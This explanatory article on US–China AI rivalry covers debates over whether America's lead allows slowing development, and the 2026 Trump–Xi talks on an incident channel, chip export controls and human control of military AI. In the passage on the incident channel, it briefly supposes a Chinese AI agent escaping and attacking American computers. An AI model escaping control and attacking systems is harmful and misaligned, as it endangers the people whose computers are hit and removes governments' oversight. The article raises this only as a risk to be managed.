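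This calculation assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, as the distillation charges imply, they would have less to copy when the Americans slowed down, and the lead would last longer than Amodei's condition suggests. People who blame Chinese progress on copying and also say that America can't risk slowing down have to explain why the copying wouldn't slow down too.

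Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, thinks no lead will ever feel big enough. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that a bigger lead would make them more comfortable with pacing, but none could say how big it needed to be. Amodei wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible". She argues that measuring the gap does little to settle whether a lead is big enough, because people also worry about China's other apparent strengths, which they often exaggerate or misunderstand.

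| Apparent Chinese advantage | Qian's reply |
|---|---|
| Talented researchers are returning to China | Of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025 |
| China generates about twice as much electricity | Industry uses most of it, and extra power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks |
| China has more data | Both countries' developers train mostly on the same internet, and China's industry for more specialised training data is young |

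Others point to China's success in selling AI products, spreading open models and putting AI to use. Qian agrees that China has some of these strengths, but thinks most would make little difference to the most advanced models during a limited slowdown.

Her conversations in Washington are anecdotal, and some of the worry she describes is reasonable, since outsiders cannot test unreleased Chinese models. Amodei's condition also doesn't require a minimum lead, since even three months would allow some slowing. But a government that wants the largest possible lead will see every month of pacing as a loss, however far ahead it is. In that case, measuring the gap more accurately would not make pacing easier.

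A Chinese company that claims to have matched the best American model may only want customers, but Americans who oppose slowing AI development can quote the claim as proof that there is no time to do so.

### Claims in US–China bargaining

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026 and agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

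The incident channel could help with a problem that public claims create. If a Chinese AI agent escaped and attacked American computers, Washington might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a private warning from Beijing could prevent that. The warning would be more believable than a boast because it would embarrass the sender. But it would also reveal something about the sender's capabilities, so a government might delay or withhold it.

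Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US government announced a rule requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule exempted companies based in the United States and was meant to stop Chinese companies from using the chips in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington went further.

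The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Rhodium Group had warned of a snowball effect, in which American controls lead China to look for leverage and China's response leads to more controls. China still went ahead with the meeting despite the dispute. Trump had put off tougher limits and told reporters that he did not want to insult China just before he arrived.

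According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a less specific account by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

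Neither government can easily check whether the other is keeping the new promise, because it cannot easily inspect the software in the other's weapons. Both may still be sincere, since neither wants a machine to start a war by mistake. The promise would be hardest to keep in a crisis, when a government that feared a faster opponent would be tempted to let its machines act alone. It also does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

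Both sides kept making competitive claims. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that at the same summit in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States was the world leader in superintelligence and would oppose any global regulation that might "control or stifle" it. The next day, Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in chips, but that American developers had to keep their lead because of "dangerous" Chinese models. He used the chip gap as evidence that the controls were working and the Chinese models as a reason America still needed them. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with the dispute over chips unresolved.
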